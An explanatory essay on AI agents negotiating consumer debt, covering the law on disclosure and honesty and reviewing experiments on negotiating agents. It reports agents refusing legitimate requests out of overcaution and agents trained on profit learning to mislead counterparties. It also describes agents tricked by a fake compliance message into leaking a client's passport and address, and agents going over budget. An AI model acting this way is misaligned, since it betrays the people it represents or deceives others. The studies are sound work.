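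The riskiest approach is for the agent to pose as Ana, saying "this is Ana" and reciting her Social Security number, perhaps in a copy of her voice. If she runs the software herself, she could argue that using it is like filling in an online form. A company whose agent poses as its customers is in a worse position, because federal law forbids using false statements to get a financial institution's customer information about another person. Ana's permission might be a defence, but that argument is untested. An agent that poses as Ana also makes real impostors harder to detect.

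The case against disclosure is that agents that identify themselves as AI may get worse treatment. Some collectors plan to hang up on bots, and disclosure makes bots easy to identify. A collector could also route these agents to a slower queue or offer them smaller discounts. Collectors that already use software to set each consumer's discount could factor in whether the consumer uses an AI agent, and which product. It is unknown whether this would raise or lower offers. A collector might offer more to an agent that tends to dispute everything and less to one that reliably recommends the first offer.

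On balance, Ana's agent should say in its first sentence, "I'm an AI system acting for Ana." It gains little by hiding this, because the buyer must confirm who it is dealing with before discussing the debt anyway. But a law requiring this disclosure should also forbid collectors to hang up or make a worse offer because of it. Otherwise, the duty would mostly burden honest agents, since fraudsters would ignore it. The agent doesn't need to name its model or supplier when asked, unless the collector needs the name to check that Ana authorised it.

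### When a notice reaches only the agent

Suppose the buyer first contacts Ana by emailing the validation notice on Monday, March 1, to an address her agent manages. Regulation F lets the buyer assume she received it five business days later, on March 8, so her 30 days to dispute the debt end on April 7. If the agent archives the email and she first sees it on April 10, she has lost her right to make the buyer pause collection.

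The consumer would have difficulty arguing that the notice never reached her. Regulation F requires a collector to send written notices in a way that is reasonably expected to give the consumer actual notice, but it doesn't require proof that she read them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, an electronic message is normally received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, "even if no individual is aware of its receipt".

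Agency law leads to a similar result if a company represents Ana. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, notice given to an agent counts as notice to the principal if the agent has authority to receive it, or reasonably appears to. What the agent knows also counts as the principal's knowledge if it is material to the agent's duties. This rule, called imputation, stops people from using an agent to avoid the legal consequences of knowing something.

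Courts generally do not impute an agent's knowledge to the principal when the agent acts against the principal for its own purposes, such as when a settlement company hides an offer to protect its fee. But they may still impute the knowledge to protect an outsider who dealt in good faith, so a debt buyer could usually rely on what it told the company.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, so strictly speaking Ana's software has no knowledge to impute to her. It is more like her mailbox, and a letter in her mailbox has been delivered. Her position would be better if the agent had told the buyer that it doesn't accept notices for her and given an address where she does. A buyer that kept writing to the agent after that would struggle to show that it reasonably expected her to get the message.

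A collector may also provide the validation information by reading it out in the first conversation. If talking to Ana's agent counts as talking to Ana, the collector's voice agent could read the whole list to her agent in under two minutes and send nothing in writing. Her agent should keep the recording and ask for a written copy.

Notice of a lawsuit must follow stricter rules. A buyer that sues must deliver the summons by a method the court allows, such as handing it to Ana or to a suitable person at her home. An email to her agent normally counts only if a court has approved it. But the buyer has an old address for Ana, and a process server may leave the papers there or wrongly swear that they were delivered. A passing mention of a case number on a call with her agent could be the only warning she gets before a default judgment.

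A consumer's agent should alert her immediately to any mention of a lawsuit, judgment or garnishment, even if it suspects a bluff. It should do the same with a validation notice, an offer that is about to expire or a payment she didn't authorise. It can leave missed calls for the weekly summary.

The alert should give Ana's deadline and attach the original document, because a summary can easily leave out the sentence about her right to dispute the debt. If she doesn't respond within a day or two, the agent should try another channel, and then contact someone she has approved in advance, such as her sister. The agent needs her approval because she may not want her sister to know about the debt.

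## May the agent withhold facts about the consumer?

Ana's agent can read her payslips, her bank balance and the messages in which her sister talks about lending her money. In an ordinary negotiation, the agent can withhold all of this from the debt buyer, because American law doesn't generally require a debtor to volunteer facts about her finances. But the agent may not lie about those facts or mislead with a partial truth. Withholding them also isn't always good for Ana, because proof that she has very little may be her best argument for a lower settlement.

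### Silence, refusal, half-truth and lie

Suppose Ana has $300 in her account and could borrow another $600 from her sister. The buyer's voice agent asks whether she could pay a $900 lump sum. Her agent could ignore the question and say that Ana is offering $500. It could say that it doesn't discuss her finances. It could say that she has $300 in her account, which is true but, as an answer to that question, implies that she can't get more. Or it could say that $300 is all she can raise, which is false.

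The law allows the agent to stay silent or refuse to answer, but it generally treats a half-truth like a lie. Under the American law of misrepresentation, a literally true statement is a misrepresentation if the speaker knows that it misleads because of what it leaves out. Silence becomes a problem mainly when something the agent said earlier stops being true. If the agent truthfully tells the debt buyer on Monday that the hospital has cut Ana's hours, and the hospital restores them on Thursday, the agent has to correct the statement before the buyer settles in reliance on it.

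A false statement can cost Ana more than the settlement saves her. The buyer could ask a court to undo a settlement it accepted because of a lie, or sue for its loss. Lying to a federally insured bank to get it to defer a loan is a federal crime. If a creditor reasonably relies on a deliberately false written statement about her finances when it extends or renews credit, she may be unable to clear that debt in bankruptcy. An oral lie about her finances normally doesn't have that effect, but an agent that negotiates by email makes all its statements in writing.

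Lawyers' professional rules don't bind software, but they distinguish withholding facts from misrepresenting them in more detail. Under Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to someone else on a client's behalf. The comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* adds that a lawyer generally has no duty to tell an opponent relevant facts, but that misleading half-truths and some omissions can amount to misrepresentation. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others* goes further by requiring a lawyer to disclose a material fact when necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids it.

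These rules allow some bluffing about price. The Bar Association of San Francisco thinks a lawyer may be able to say "My client's not going to pay more than $100", but most likely can't say that the client's insurance is limited to $100,000 if the lawyer knows that is false. The American Bar Association explained the difference in a 2006 opinion, which Todd cites in a column for the District of Columbia Bar. It reasoned that people in a negotiation don't normally rely on what the other side says about its goals or willingness to compromise.

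By that standard, Ana's agent may say "Ana won't pay more than $500" as posturing, but it would be lying if it said she doesn't have more than $500 when she does. The agent doesn't need to posture, because "Ana is offering $500" is true and works just as well.

A refusal can also give away the answer. If the agent says "no" whenever the consumer can't borrow from family and "I'd rather not say" whenever she can, a debt buyer that talks to thousands of copies of the same agent will soon learn that a refusal means yes. The agent should refuse to answer any question about family money, whatever the answer would be.

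The buyer's lawyers are also free to keep quiet. The State Bar of Arizona summarises a 1994 American Bar Association opinion that lawyers have no ethical duty to tell the other side that the limitation period has run on a claim under negotiation. So Ana's agent can't treat the buyer's silence about the deadline as a sign that there is still time to sue.

### The duty to keep Ana's secrets

Ana's right to withhold a fact would do little to protect her if her agent could reveal the fact freely. Section 8.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. A negotiation company that sold the debt buyer a list of customers with savings would breach this duty.

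The duty applies to the company, not to its software, because only a person can be an agent under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). If Ana runs the software herself, she has to rely on its design and the supplier's contract and privacy policy.

A company that represents Ana also needs her authority to disclose facts about her. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has told it. Nothing in Ana's instructions to her agent suggests that she wants it to disclose her bank balance. A company with the same instructions should ask her before it mentions her illness, even if it expects that mentioning it would win a discount.

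### When Ana has to answer

Once a court requires an answer, an agent that keeps refusing can do Ana serious harm.

If the consumer files for bankruptcy, she must list her property, debts, income and expenses under penalty of perjury, and answer a trustee's questions under oath at a meeting that her creditors may attend. In return, filing stops most collection at once. Deliberately hiding an asset is a crime, and the court can refuse to cancel her debts if she does it. Her agent can gather payslips and fill in the forms, but she needs to check them because she signs them.

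A debt buyer that wins a judgment can also make the consumer answer questions about her finances. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Negotiating with a debt collector or debt buyer* tells people that they don't have to share financial information with a creditor unless a judge orders it, in court or through a "citation to discover assets". Other states have similar procedures, often called a debtor's examination, in which the buyer's lawyer can ask where she works and banks, and she answers under oath. If she ignores the order, the court may hold her in contempt. Before judgment, the buyer can use ordinary discovery to ask about the debt, such as when she last paid, but her employer's name usually has no bearing on whether she owes the money.

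Hardship schemes require proof too, but only from people who choose to apply. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States must have a financial assistance policy and can ask for evidence of income before they reduce a bill. Under Australia's National Credit Code, a lender has 21 days after a borrower's hardship notice to ask for more information, which must be relevant to whether she can pay or how to change the contract. The relevance requirement gives a consumer's agent a reason to send income figures but decline to send a full year of bank statements, which would also show the shops and clinics she paid.

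### What particular facts cost

The name of Ana's employer is probably the most valuable fact the buyer lacks. With a judgment and that name, it can garnish her wages. Federal law limits the buyer to a quarter of her take-home pay and protects the first 30 times the hourly minimum wage each week, which is $217.50 at a minimum wage of $7.25. If Ana takes home $300 a week, the buyer can take $75 and collect the whole $2,400 in 32 weeks, before interest and costs. If she takes home $230, it can take $12.50 a week and needs almost four years, and if she takes home $210, it can't take anything.

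A consumer's payslip shows how much she earns, which may help her, and also names her employer, which can only hurt her. Her agent should send the figure and remove the employer's name, much as Washington requires credit services organisations to redact some personal details.

The name of Ana's bank matters for the same reason. A buyer with a judgment can seize money in the account. Even if nobody asks, paying her first $40 instalment by check would reveal the bank and the account number.

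Illinois Legal Aid Online warns that a creditor will analyse whatever a debtor provides to see whether it could collect more than the settlement would bring. But some facts make a lawsuit look like a waste of money, such as having income legally protected from collection, owning no house or land, or owing more on a car than it is worth. California Courts' *Negotiate with a debt collector* suggests that people list such facts before they negotiate. If these are true of Ana, they support a low offer.

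Admitting that she owes a debt may cost a consumer more than disclosing any other fact. Acknowledging an old debt or making a small payment on it may restart the time limit for suing, according to Illinois Legal Aid Online. Suppose Ana lives in a state with a three-year limit and last made a payment four and a half years ago. The company that bought her $2,400 debt lost its right to sue 18 months ago. If she pays $40 as a gesture of good faith, the company may get another three years to sue her for the remaining $2,360.

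New York no longer lets a payment or an acknowledgment revive an expired consumer credit debt. Many states that allow revival require an acknowledgment to be written and signed. That protects Ana on the phone but perhaps not by email, since a typed name can count as a signature.

Ana's agent shouldn't mention her hardship, or let her pay anything, until it has worked out whether the deadline has passed. A considerate agent could easily make the mistake of writing, "Ana knows she owes this money, but she has been ill and can only manage $40 a month." A safer message would say that Ana doesn't acknowledge the debt, that the buyer hasn't shown when she last paid, and that she would consider a written proposal to close the account.

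Once the buyer has a fact, Ana can't control where it goes. The buyer can record her agent's calls and resell her account with everything it has learned. It may also fail to keep the file secure. David's *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (2026) reports that the independent researcher Eaton Zveare found two flaws at Credit Nirvana, an Indian company whose AI agents call borrowers for lenders. The flaws exposed 315,000 call recordings and 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports.

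Both flaws were simple. The web page for the company's AI call centre contained a secret key in code that every visitor's browser downloaded. The main collection platform trusted the username a browser sent and never checked the login token. The software had also transcribed and analysed the recorded calls and suggested a next step for each borrower, so an intruder could have read the company's conclusions as well as what the borrowers said.

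Credit Nirvana fixed both flaws on June 2, 2026, the day it learned of them, and David knows of no report that anyone else exploited them. But a borrower who explained an illness to one of these agents could not have known that strangers could access the recording.

### When proof works better than silence

Whether a debtor gains from silence depends on how much she can pay and what the collector assumes about people who stay silent. Suppose a third of debtors can pay at most $300, a third $900 and a third $1,500. The collector doesn't know how much any particular debtor can pay. It makes one final demand, and everybody who can pay it does.

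| Demand | Who pays | Average received per debtor |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | Everyone | $300 |
| $900 | Those who can pay $900 or $1,500 | $600 |
| $1,500 | Only those who can pay $1,500 | $500 |

The collector does best by demanding $900. People who could have paid $1,500 save $600 because the collector doesn't know they can pay that much. People who could pay only $300 get no deal and still face a lawsuit over the whole debt.

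Now suppose the poorest can prove what they have. The collector settles with them for $300. Everyone who stays silent can pay either $900 or $1,500. The collector still demands $900 from them, because a certain $900 is better than a one-in-two chance of $1,500, which is worth $750. The poorest now get a settlement and nobody else pays more. The collector also gains, because its average recovery rises from $600 to $700.

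But withholding facts may not protect the consumer for long. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how silence can stop working for sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost. The seller with the best product proves its quality. Buyers then think less of every product without proof, so the seller with the best of those has a reason to prove quality too. This continues until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst product. Among debtors, the poorest would prove their finances first, then the next poorest, until the collector assumes that anyone who stays silent can pay the most.

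In the example this process stops early, because someone who can pay $900 faces a demand of $900 with or without proof. The collector can restart it by offering to settle for $850 with anyone who proves that $900 is the most they can pay. All of the $900 debtors will then send their proof. Only the $1,500 debtors will stay silent, so the collector can demand the full $1,500 from them. Each of them pays $600 more than before, and the collector's average rises to about $883. A message that says "Connect your bank account for an extra discount" could work in this way.

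Real collections don't meet all the conditions for the full result. The payslip that shows Ana's low income also names her employer, so using it as proof reveals where she works. Someone who earns cash and has no bank account may be unable to prove anything. Many people stay silent because they are afraid to open the letter, so a sensible collector won't assume that a silent person is rich.

AI agents could bring collections closer to the theory. If collectors know that a popular agent can read its users' bank accounts, they will find it hard to believe that a consumer can't prove how much money she has, and will be more likely to take a refusal to disclose it as a sign that she can pay.

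What Ana has to disclose depends on the questions in the hardship form. She can truthfully prove that she has $300 if the question is about her account balance, but if it is about whether family could help, she has to mention her sister or give up on the form.

### Can AI agents keep a secret?

All of this assumes that the agent can withhold what Ana wants it to, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many agents can't do so reliably.

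*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) simulated 200 negotiations, each with three to seven AI agents and up to ten rounds to agree. Every agent had private facts that mattered to the outcome and faced a penalty for revealing them. Another model read the transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each fact. When the instructions didn't identify the private facts, GPT-5 leaked 35.1 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0 percent. When the instructions did, the rates were still 25.0 and 50.7 percent.

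Most of these leaks were hints, and GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5 percent of the facts it knew to be private. But the other agents in this experiment didn't try to extract secrets, and a collector's agent might.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested conditions closer to Ana's. Seventeen models that anyone can download bargained for a consumer over matters such as refunds and hospital bills. The counterparty followed a script that sometimes included pressure or trickery. The models revealed the consumer's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model, and all but one revealed it more often than they broke it. One model told an internet company that its client wanted a $165 credit and would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and the company gave her $145.

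Liu also measured how much the consumer loses when the agent states the consumer's limit. A simple rule-based agent that didn't state the limit won, on average, 70 percent of the possible gain beyond it. When the agent followed the same strategy but stated the limit, it won none of that gain. In comparable deals by two of the language models, stating the limit reduced the share won by about 30 percentage points. These losses are close to a worst case, because Liu's scripted counterparty always holds out for a limit it has heard, and many real counterparties don't.

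Some models disclosed information far more sensitive than a price. One gave its client's passport number and home address in reply to a message disguised as an automated compliance check. Another supplied the last four digits of a Social Security number "for security". A genuine collector may also ask for those digits, so Ana's agent should check who is asking before sharing them.

The larger commercial models did better in a test by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*. Some of their scenarios involve consumer complaints, built partly from CFPB records, in which the consumer's financial distress is one of the things to protect. A second model reads the agent's reply and tries to work out the private facts. Each fact has a weight from 1 to 3 for the harm it could do, and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of it the reader could recover:

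leakage = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose Ana's employer and her sister's offer each have weight 3, and her late rent has weight 2. A reply that states the late rent outright (scored 1) and hints at the employer (scored 0.33) leaks (2 + 0.99) ÷ 8, or about 37 percent.

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3 percent and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3 percent. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, leaked 57.7 percent, which Huang and colleagues cut to 19.0 percent with special training. Training also cut the leak rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model, from 37.0 to 5.6 percent and made it slightly better at its task. These figures are for single replies, and a debt negotiation may need dozens. The trained models' remaining leaks often came from supporting a legitimate request with a private fact that nobody had asked for. An agent might mention Ana's illness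 in the same way.

An agent that refuses everything would leak nothing, but it would be useless to Ana. An overcautious agent might, for example, refuse to send the buyer her proof of income after she had told it to. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models for both leaks and failures to carry out legitimate requests. Three very cautious models leaked in only 3 percent of conversations but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67 percent. Nine others leaked in 12 percent and failed legitimate requests in 14 percent. None of the methods that Li and Shi tried reduced one failure without increasing the other. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate consumers' bills.) Later training results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be less rigid, at least for small models.

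Agents may also protect a secret by misleading people, which is the one thing the law forbids. In Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen's *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), pairs of agents haggled over goods such as rice and soap. A judge model scored their honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against their own interest. Agents that knew both sides' limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with all five models tested, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". When the researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest.

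Huang and colleagues found much less of this. Human reviewers confirmed false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 percent of the replies they sampled, and the training didn't noticeably change the rate. The difference may be that Huang and colleagues rewarded completing the task without leaking, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues based the reward on money. A company that trains its agent only on the size of the discount should expect it to learn to mislead collectors, and Ana could lose her settlement as a result.

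Huang and colleagues also left out cases in which the law requires disclosure, so their results don't show whether an agent trained to withhold would recognise a citation to discover assets as such a case and stop withholding.

### Telling the agent less and proving less

An agent can't reveal information it doesn't have. Ana could give her agent the buyer's letters and permission to offer up to $500, but deny it access to her bank account and messages. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system called AirGapAgent, which gives an agent only the data relevant to its task. Two programs could also share the work. One would read Ana's accounts and calculate what she can afford, and the other would talk to the buyer and have access only to the next offer. Restricting access would also limit what a trick message could extract. The drawback is that the agent has to ask Ana more often, and she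 got it partly to avoid dealing with the debt.

A filter on outgoing messages is a useful second safeguard. It can reliably block an account number or the name of the hospital, but it may miss a description of her job such as "she does nights in the laundry".

Neither measure stops the agent's offers from revealing Ana's budget. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Anyone can guess roughly where it will stop. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, machine-learning models that saw only this kind of bargaining behaviour estimated the budget to within 5 percent of the possible range about 82 percent of the time. When Rani added random variation to the offers, the models succeeded 33 to 40 percent of the time, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell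 from 97 to 90 percent. However, the models had been trained on offers without the variation, and a collector that bargained with such agents every day would adapt. It is simpler for Ana to tell the agent that her limit is $500. Its offers will then converge on $500, and the buyer will learn nothing about the $900.

Ana could prove hardship without showing the buyer her accounts by asking a credit counsellor or a bank-data service to confirm a single statement, such as that she takes home less than $217.50 a week. The buyer would learn that suing her is pointless, but not where she works. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could do the same in software. Somebody would still have to vouch for the underlying payslips, and as Rani points out, such a proof doesn't hide what the offers reveal.

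The certificate should show only whether a debtor can pay more than a given amount. In the example with three kinds of debtor, a certificate that reads only "can't pay more than $300" gets the poorest a settlement, and the collector still can't tell the $900 and $1,500 debtors apart. If certificates stated exactly what each person can pay, the collector could use its $50 discount to tell them apart. The issuer should also make the certificate free, because a person with $300 can't spare much of it for a fee.

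No general rule requires a US debt buyer to accept such a certificate. A buyer that trusts the issuer has a financial reason to accept it, because the $300 settlements come from people who would otherwise have paid nothing.

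## What does it cost a consumer to have the weaker agent?

An agent can keep all of Ana's secrets and still get her a bad deal. In experiments with ordinary goods, the side with the weaker agent usually got a price 1 to 14 percent worse. For someone in debt, a bigger risk is that a weak agent will agree to payments she can't afford. A debt buyer also has advantages that don't depend on its AI model, and in Ana's case these probably matter more than negotiating skill.

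### Human and AI callers at a Chinese lender

The best field evidence is about the collector's side. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an online consumer lender in China that used human and AI callers to pursue late payments in 2021 and 2022.

The lender ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment, and human callers handled the other half. Humans called everyone from day six. By day five, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but was still 0.7 a year later. Borrowers who had started with an AI caller were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely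 to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

The lender left almost all debts of 300 yuan or less with AI callers permanently, while humans took over the larger ones by day six. As a second test, Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this cutoff with debts just above it. The borrowers in the two groups were otherwise very similar. The AI callers had collected 9 points less after a month and about 5 points less after a year. The long-run gap was widest for borrowers with poor credit scores, who probably needed more than a reminder.

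Human callers phoned more often, which explains part of the difference. But even on the first call that a borrower answered, AI callers were 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay, and borrowers were less likely to keep a promise they had made to an AI caller.

These AI callers were much simpler than today's. They had an obviously synthetic voice and sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories. They asked for payment within two hours and could extend the deadline only to the end of the day. They might suggest that a borrower who was short of money borrow from family or friends. They didn't negotiate the amount, so the study measures how well a caller presses people to pay, not how well it bargains.

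The human callers' main strength seems to have been getting borrowers to make promises they felt bound by. That strength should matter much less when a consumer's agent answers the phone, however basic the agent is.

### AI on both sides of a debt

In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations between AI debt collectors and AI debtors. They generated 975 artificial debt records from a Chinese finance company's data and used 390 for testing. Fourteen models each played the collector. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B played the debtor, and only it knew the debtor's assets, income and spending. The two sides had to agree on a discount of up to 30 percent, a first payment of 5 to 50 percent, a deadline of up to 14 days for that payment, and 3 to 24 monthly instalments for the rest.

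Two finance professionals who played the collector for comparison recovered 98.5 percent of the money and received the first quarter of it in about 18 days. The models recovered 87 to 96 percent and took 21 to 51 days to receive the first quarter. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models conceded too much.

Most of the models' deals left debtors in worse financial health than the professionals' deals did. Although GPT-4o recovered less than the professionals, its debtors spent about six days in the lowest band of assets over the following two years, compared with about four for the professionals' debtors. The models made concessions without fitting the terms to the debtor's circumstances. For example, a 10 percent discount doesn't help someone whose problem is that the first payment falls due before payday.

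Ana also shouldn't count on a collector's agent staying generous, because the collector can correct that fairly easily. Wang and colleagues added one module that sorted debtors into four groups and planned a strategy, and another that generated feedback on each round of offers. The creditor's overall score rose from 0.740 to 0.847, and the score for the debtor's financial health fell from 0.771 to 0.706. With the planning module alone, the financial health score fell to 0.335.

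Wang and colleagues also kept the collector's model fixed and changed the debtor's. Doubao, a Chinese model, got debtors an average of about 17 percent off, while GPT-4o got about 6 percent. On Ana's $2,400 debt, that is a difference of $264. This is only a rough guide, because they were studying collectors and designed no measures for debtors' agents. GPT-4o had recovered more than Doubao as the collector, so a model that does well for one side may not do well for the other.

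In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 real collection conversations to make the simulated debtors more realistic, giving each a temperament, a way of speaking and some misunderstandings about law and money. Most of the 16 models they tested as collectors reached agreement less than 75 percent of the time, and many still conceded too much.

Collectors reached agreement with 80 percent of the debtors whom Yang and colleagues classed as helpless, but with 53 percent of the confrontational ones. The helpless debtors' plans were the least affordable in the short term and the least sustainable in the long term. Their long-term sustainability score was 90.7 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for the confrontational debtors. Even so, a model that rated each conversation from the debtor's side scored satisfaction at 7.5 for the helpless debtors and 6.1 for the confrontational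 ones.

If real collectors' agents behave in the same way, even a modestly capable agent could help a consumer by not sounding helpless. After checking the deadline for suing, it could state that Ana has $40 a month left after essentials, whereas Ana might apologise and agree to pay $60.

Other simulations suggest tactics that collectors might add. In *EmoDistill* (2026), the creditor's agent negotiates over an overdue business debt, with instructions to minimise the days until payment and never to repeat the debtor's exact number, on the grounds that doing so shows weakness. In *EmoMAS* (2026), the creditor's system labels the debtor's messages with one of seven emotions, such as fear, anger or sadness, so a debtor's agent that writes in plain figures gives it little to react to.

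All these debtors were simulated. Wang's and Yang's teams both include researchers from Ant Group, a Chinese finance company, and mainly aimed to build better collectors.

### Kikoff's pilot

Kikoff (2025) reported that in a pilot, its voice agent reached agreement in 77.5 percent of cases over three months, while its human negotiators did so in 69.1 percent. The agent cut debts by an average of 30 percent, which Kikoff said matched what human negotiators typically get.

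Kikoff didn't publish the number of cases or explain how it divided them between software and staff. The division matters because some debts are easier to settle than others. Suppose software and staff each settle 85 percent of easy accounts and 60 percent of hard ones. If 70 percent of the software's accounts are easy but only about 36 percent of the staff's are, the software will settle 77.5 percent and the staff 69 percent, although neither is better at the job. The division could be uneven in this way because a company trying out new software has good reasons to start it on easy accounts.

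The 30 percent figure has no baseline either. Some collectors may give that discount to anyone who asks. The announcement also doesn't cover whether customers finished paying, or whether any of the debts were too old for the collector to sue over. Total savings were just over $100,000, so at a 30 percent reduction the debts added up to only about $333,000.

A 30 percent reduction, which would presumably have counted as a success in the pilot, would leave Ana owing $1,680, nearly twice the most she could raise.

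### What a weaker model costs in ordinary bargaining

Research on ordinary goods has compared strong and weak agents more directly. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The baseline used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, on both sides.

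Buyers with a weaker model paid 1.1 to 2.1 percent more than in the baseline, and sellers with a weaker model earned 7 to 14 percent less. These averages cover only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect house sales.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model changed the discount by 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model changed it by 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. Ana is in roughly the buyer's position, since she is paying from a limited budget. If the pattern carries over to debt, the collector's choice of model could affect her more than her own choice does.

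A 2 percent overpayment on a $900 settlement is only $18. Going over budget is a bigger danger. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, while most of the stronger models stayed below 3 percent. The problem was worst when the budget was low, as a debtor's usually is.

Some agents made the opposite mistake and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they reached the 30-round limit. A shopper loses little from such a deadlock because she can go to another shop. But Ana can settle only with the debt buyer, which can sue her while the agents are still negotiating.

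Zhu and colleagues also found that agents bargained less hard when they had more money to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents revealed a large budget and then paid more than the list price. This is another reason for Ana to tell her agent that its limit is $500, even though she could raise $900.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a much larger difference in serious errors. They ran 9,840 simulated negotiations in which a company and its supplier bargained over a quantity and a payment. Both agents had the formulas for their own profits. The least capable group of models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and 0.0 percent for the top ones.

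The equivalent error for Ana would be a plan that costs $75 a month when she has $40. She would probably miss the third or fourth payment, and by then her first payment might have restarted the time limit for suing her.

Capability less reliably predicted which side got the better price. Against GPT-5.2 as the seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9 percent of the gains and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. But when the top models from different companies bargained with each other, the most capable Qwen model was the worst seller and kept only 27 percent of the gains. The split depended most on how patient Liang and Xu instructed each agent to be about delays, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that their design produced. However, both agents knew each other's patience setting, while a real debt buyer would have to guess how long Ana can wait.

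Even strong models depend heavily on the opening offer. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. When a model bargained against itself, the correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always led to a higher price.)

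Debt negotiations usually open with the full balance. An agent that works down from $2,400 may treat $1,600 as a good result even though Ana can't afford it. An agent that started from what she can pay would rule that figure out.

### Do people notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested strong and weak agents with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents traded in an office marketplace without asking anyone to approve a deal. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

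An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, or bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost the person it represented roughly 12 or 13 percent. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

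The study was too small, and its prices too low, to prove that people can't notice the difference. But its participants knew roughly what a used bicycle is worth, whereas Ana will see only one settlement for one debt and won't know what other people paid to settle theirs.

A consumer probably couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to be tough. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much, after adjusting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

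Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these experiments. As of December 2026, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The top models in Liang and Xu's study no longer accepted loss-making contracts, so the newest ones should rarely do so. But the gap between the two sides could persist, because a free agent on Ana's phone may run on a small model while the debt buyer pays for a large one.

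### What a better model would not give Ana

Even if Ana's agent and the buyer's voice agent ran on the same model, the buyer would still know more than Ana, negotiate more often, choose the terms on offer and be able to sue.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) shows how much knowledge matters when skill is equal. GPT-5.1 played every participant in a simulated market, where four customers had to rely on four experts to diagnose a problem, as a driver relies on a garage. Unless instructed to care about the customers, the experts tried to cheat them where they could, by doing too little work, doing unnecessary work or charging for work they hadn't done. The customers looked at the price and overlooked the experts' incentive to cheat. When the rules made experts liable for solving the problem, every customer was willing to take part, although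 the experts could still overcharge.

A debt buyer knows what thousands of other debtors accepted, how long they held out and which of them stopped paying. It can offer a $900 settlement to a thousand people and $1,100 to another thousand, then compare the results. A better model might help Ana guess the lowest offer the buyer would take, but it wouldn't have those results. A service that negotiates for thousands of consumers could build its own record of what each collector has accepted, and a fairly ordinary model could use that record.

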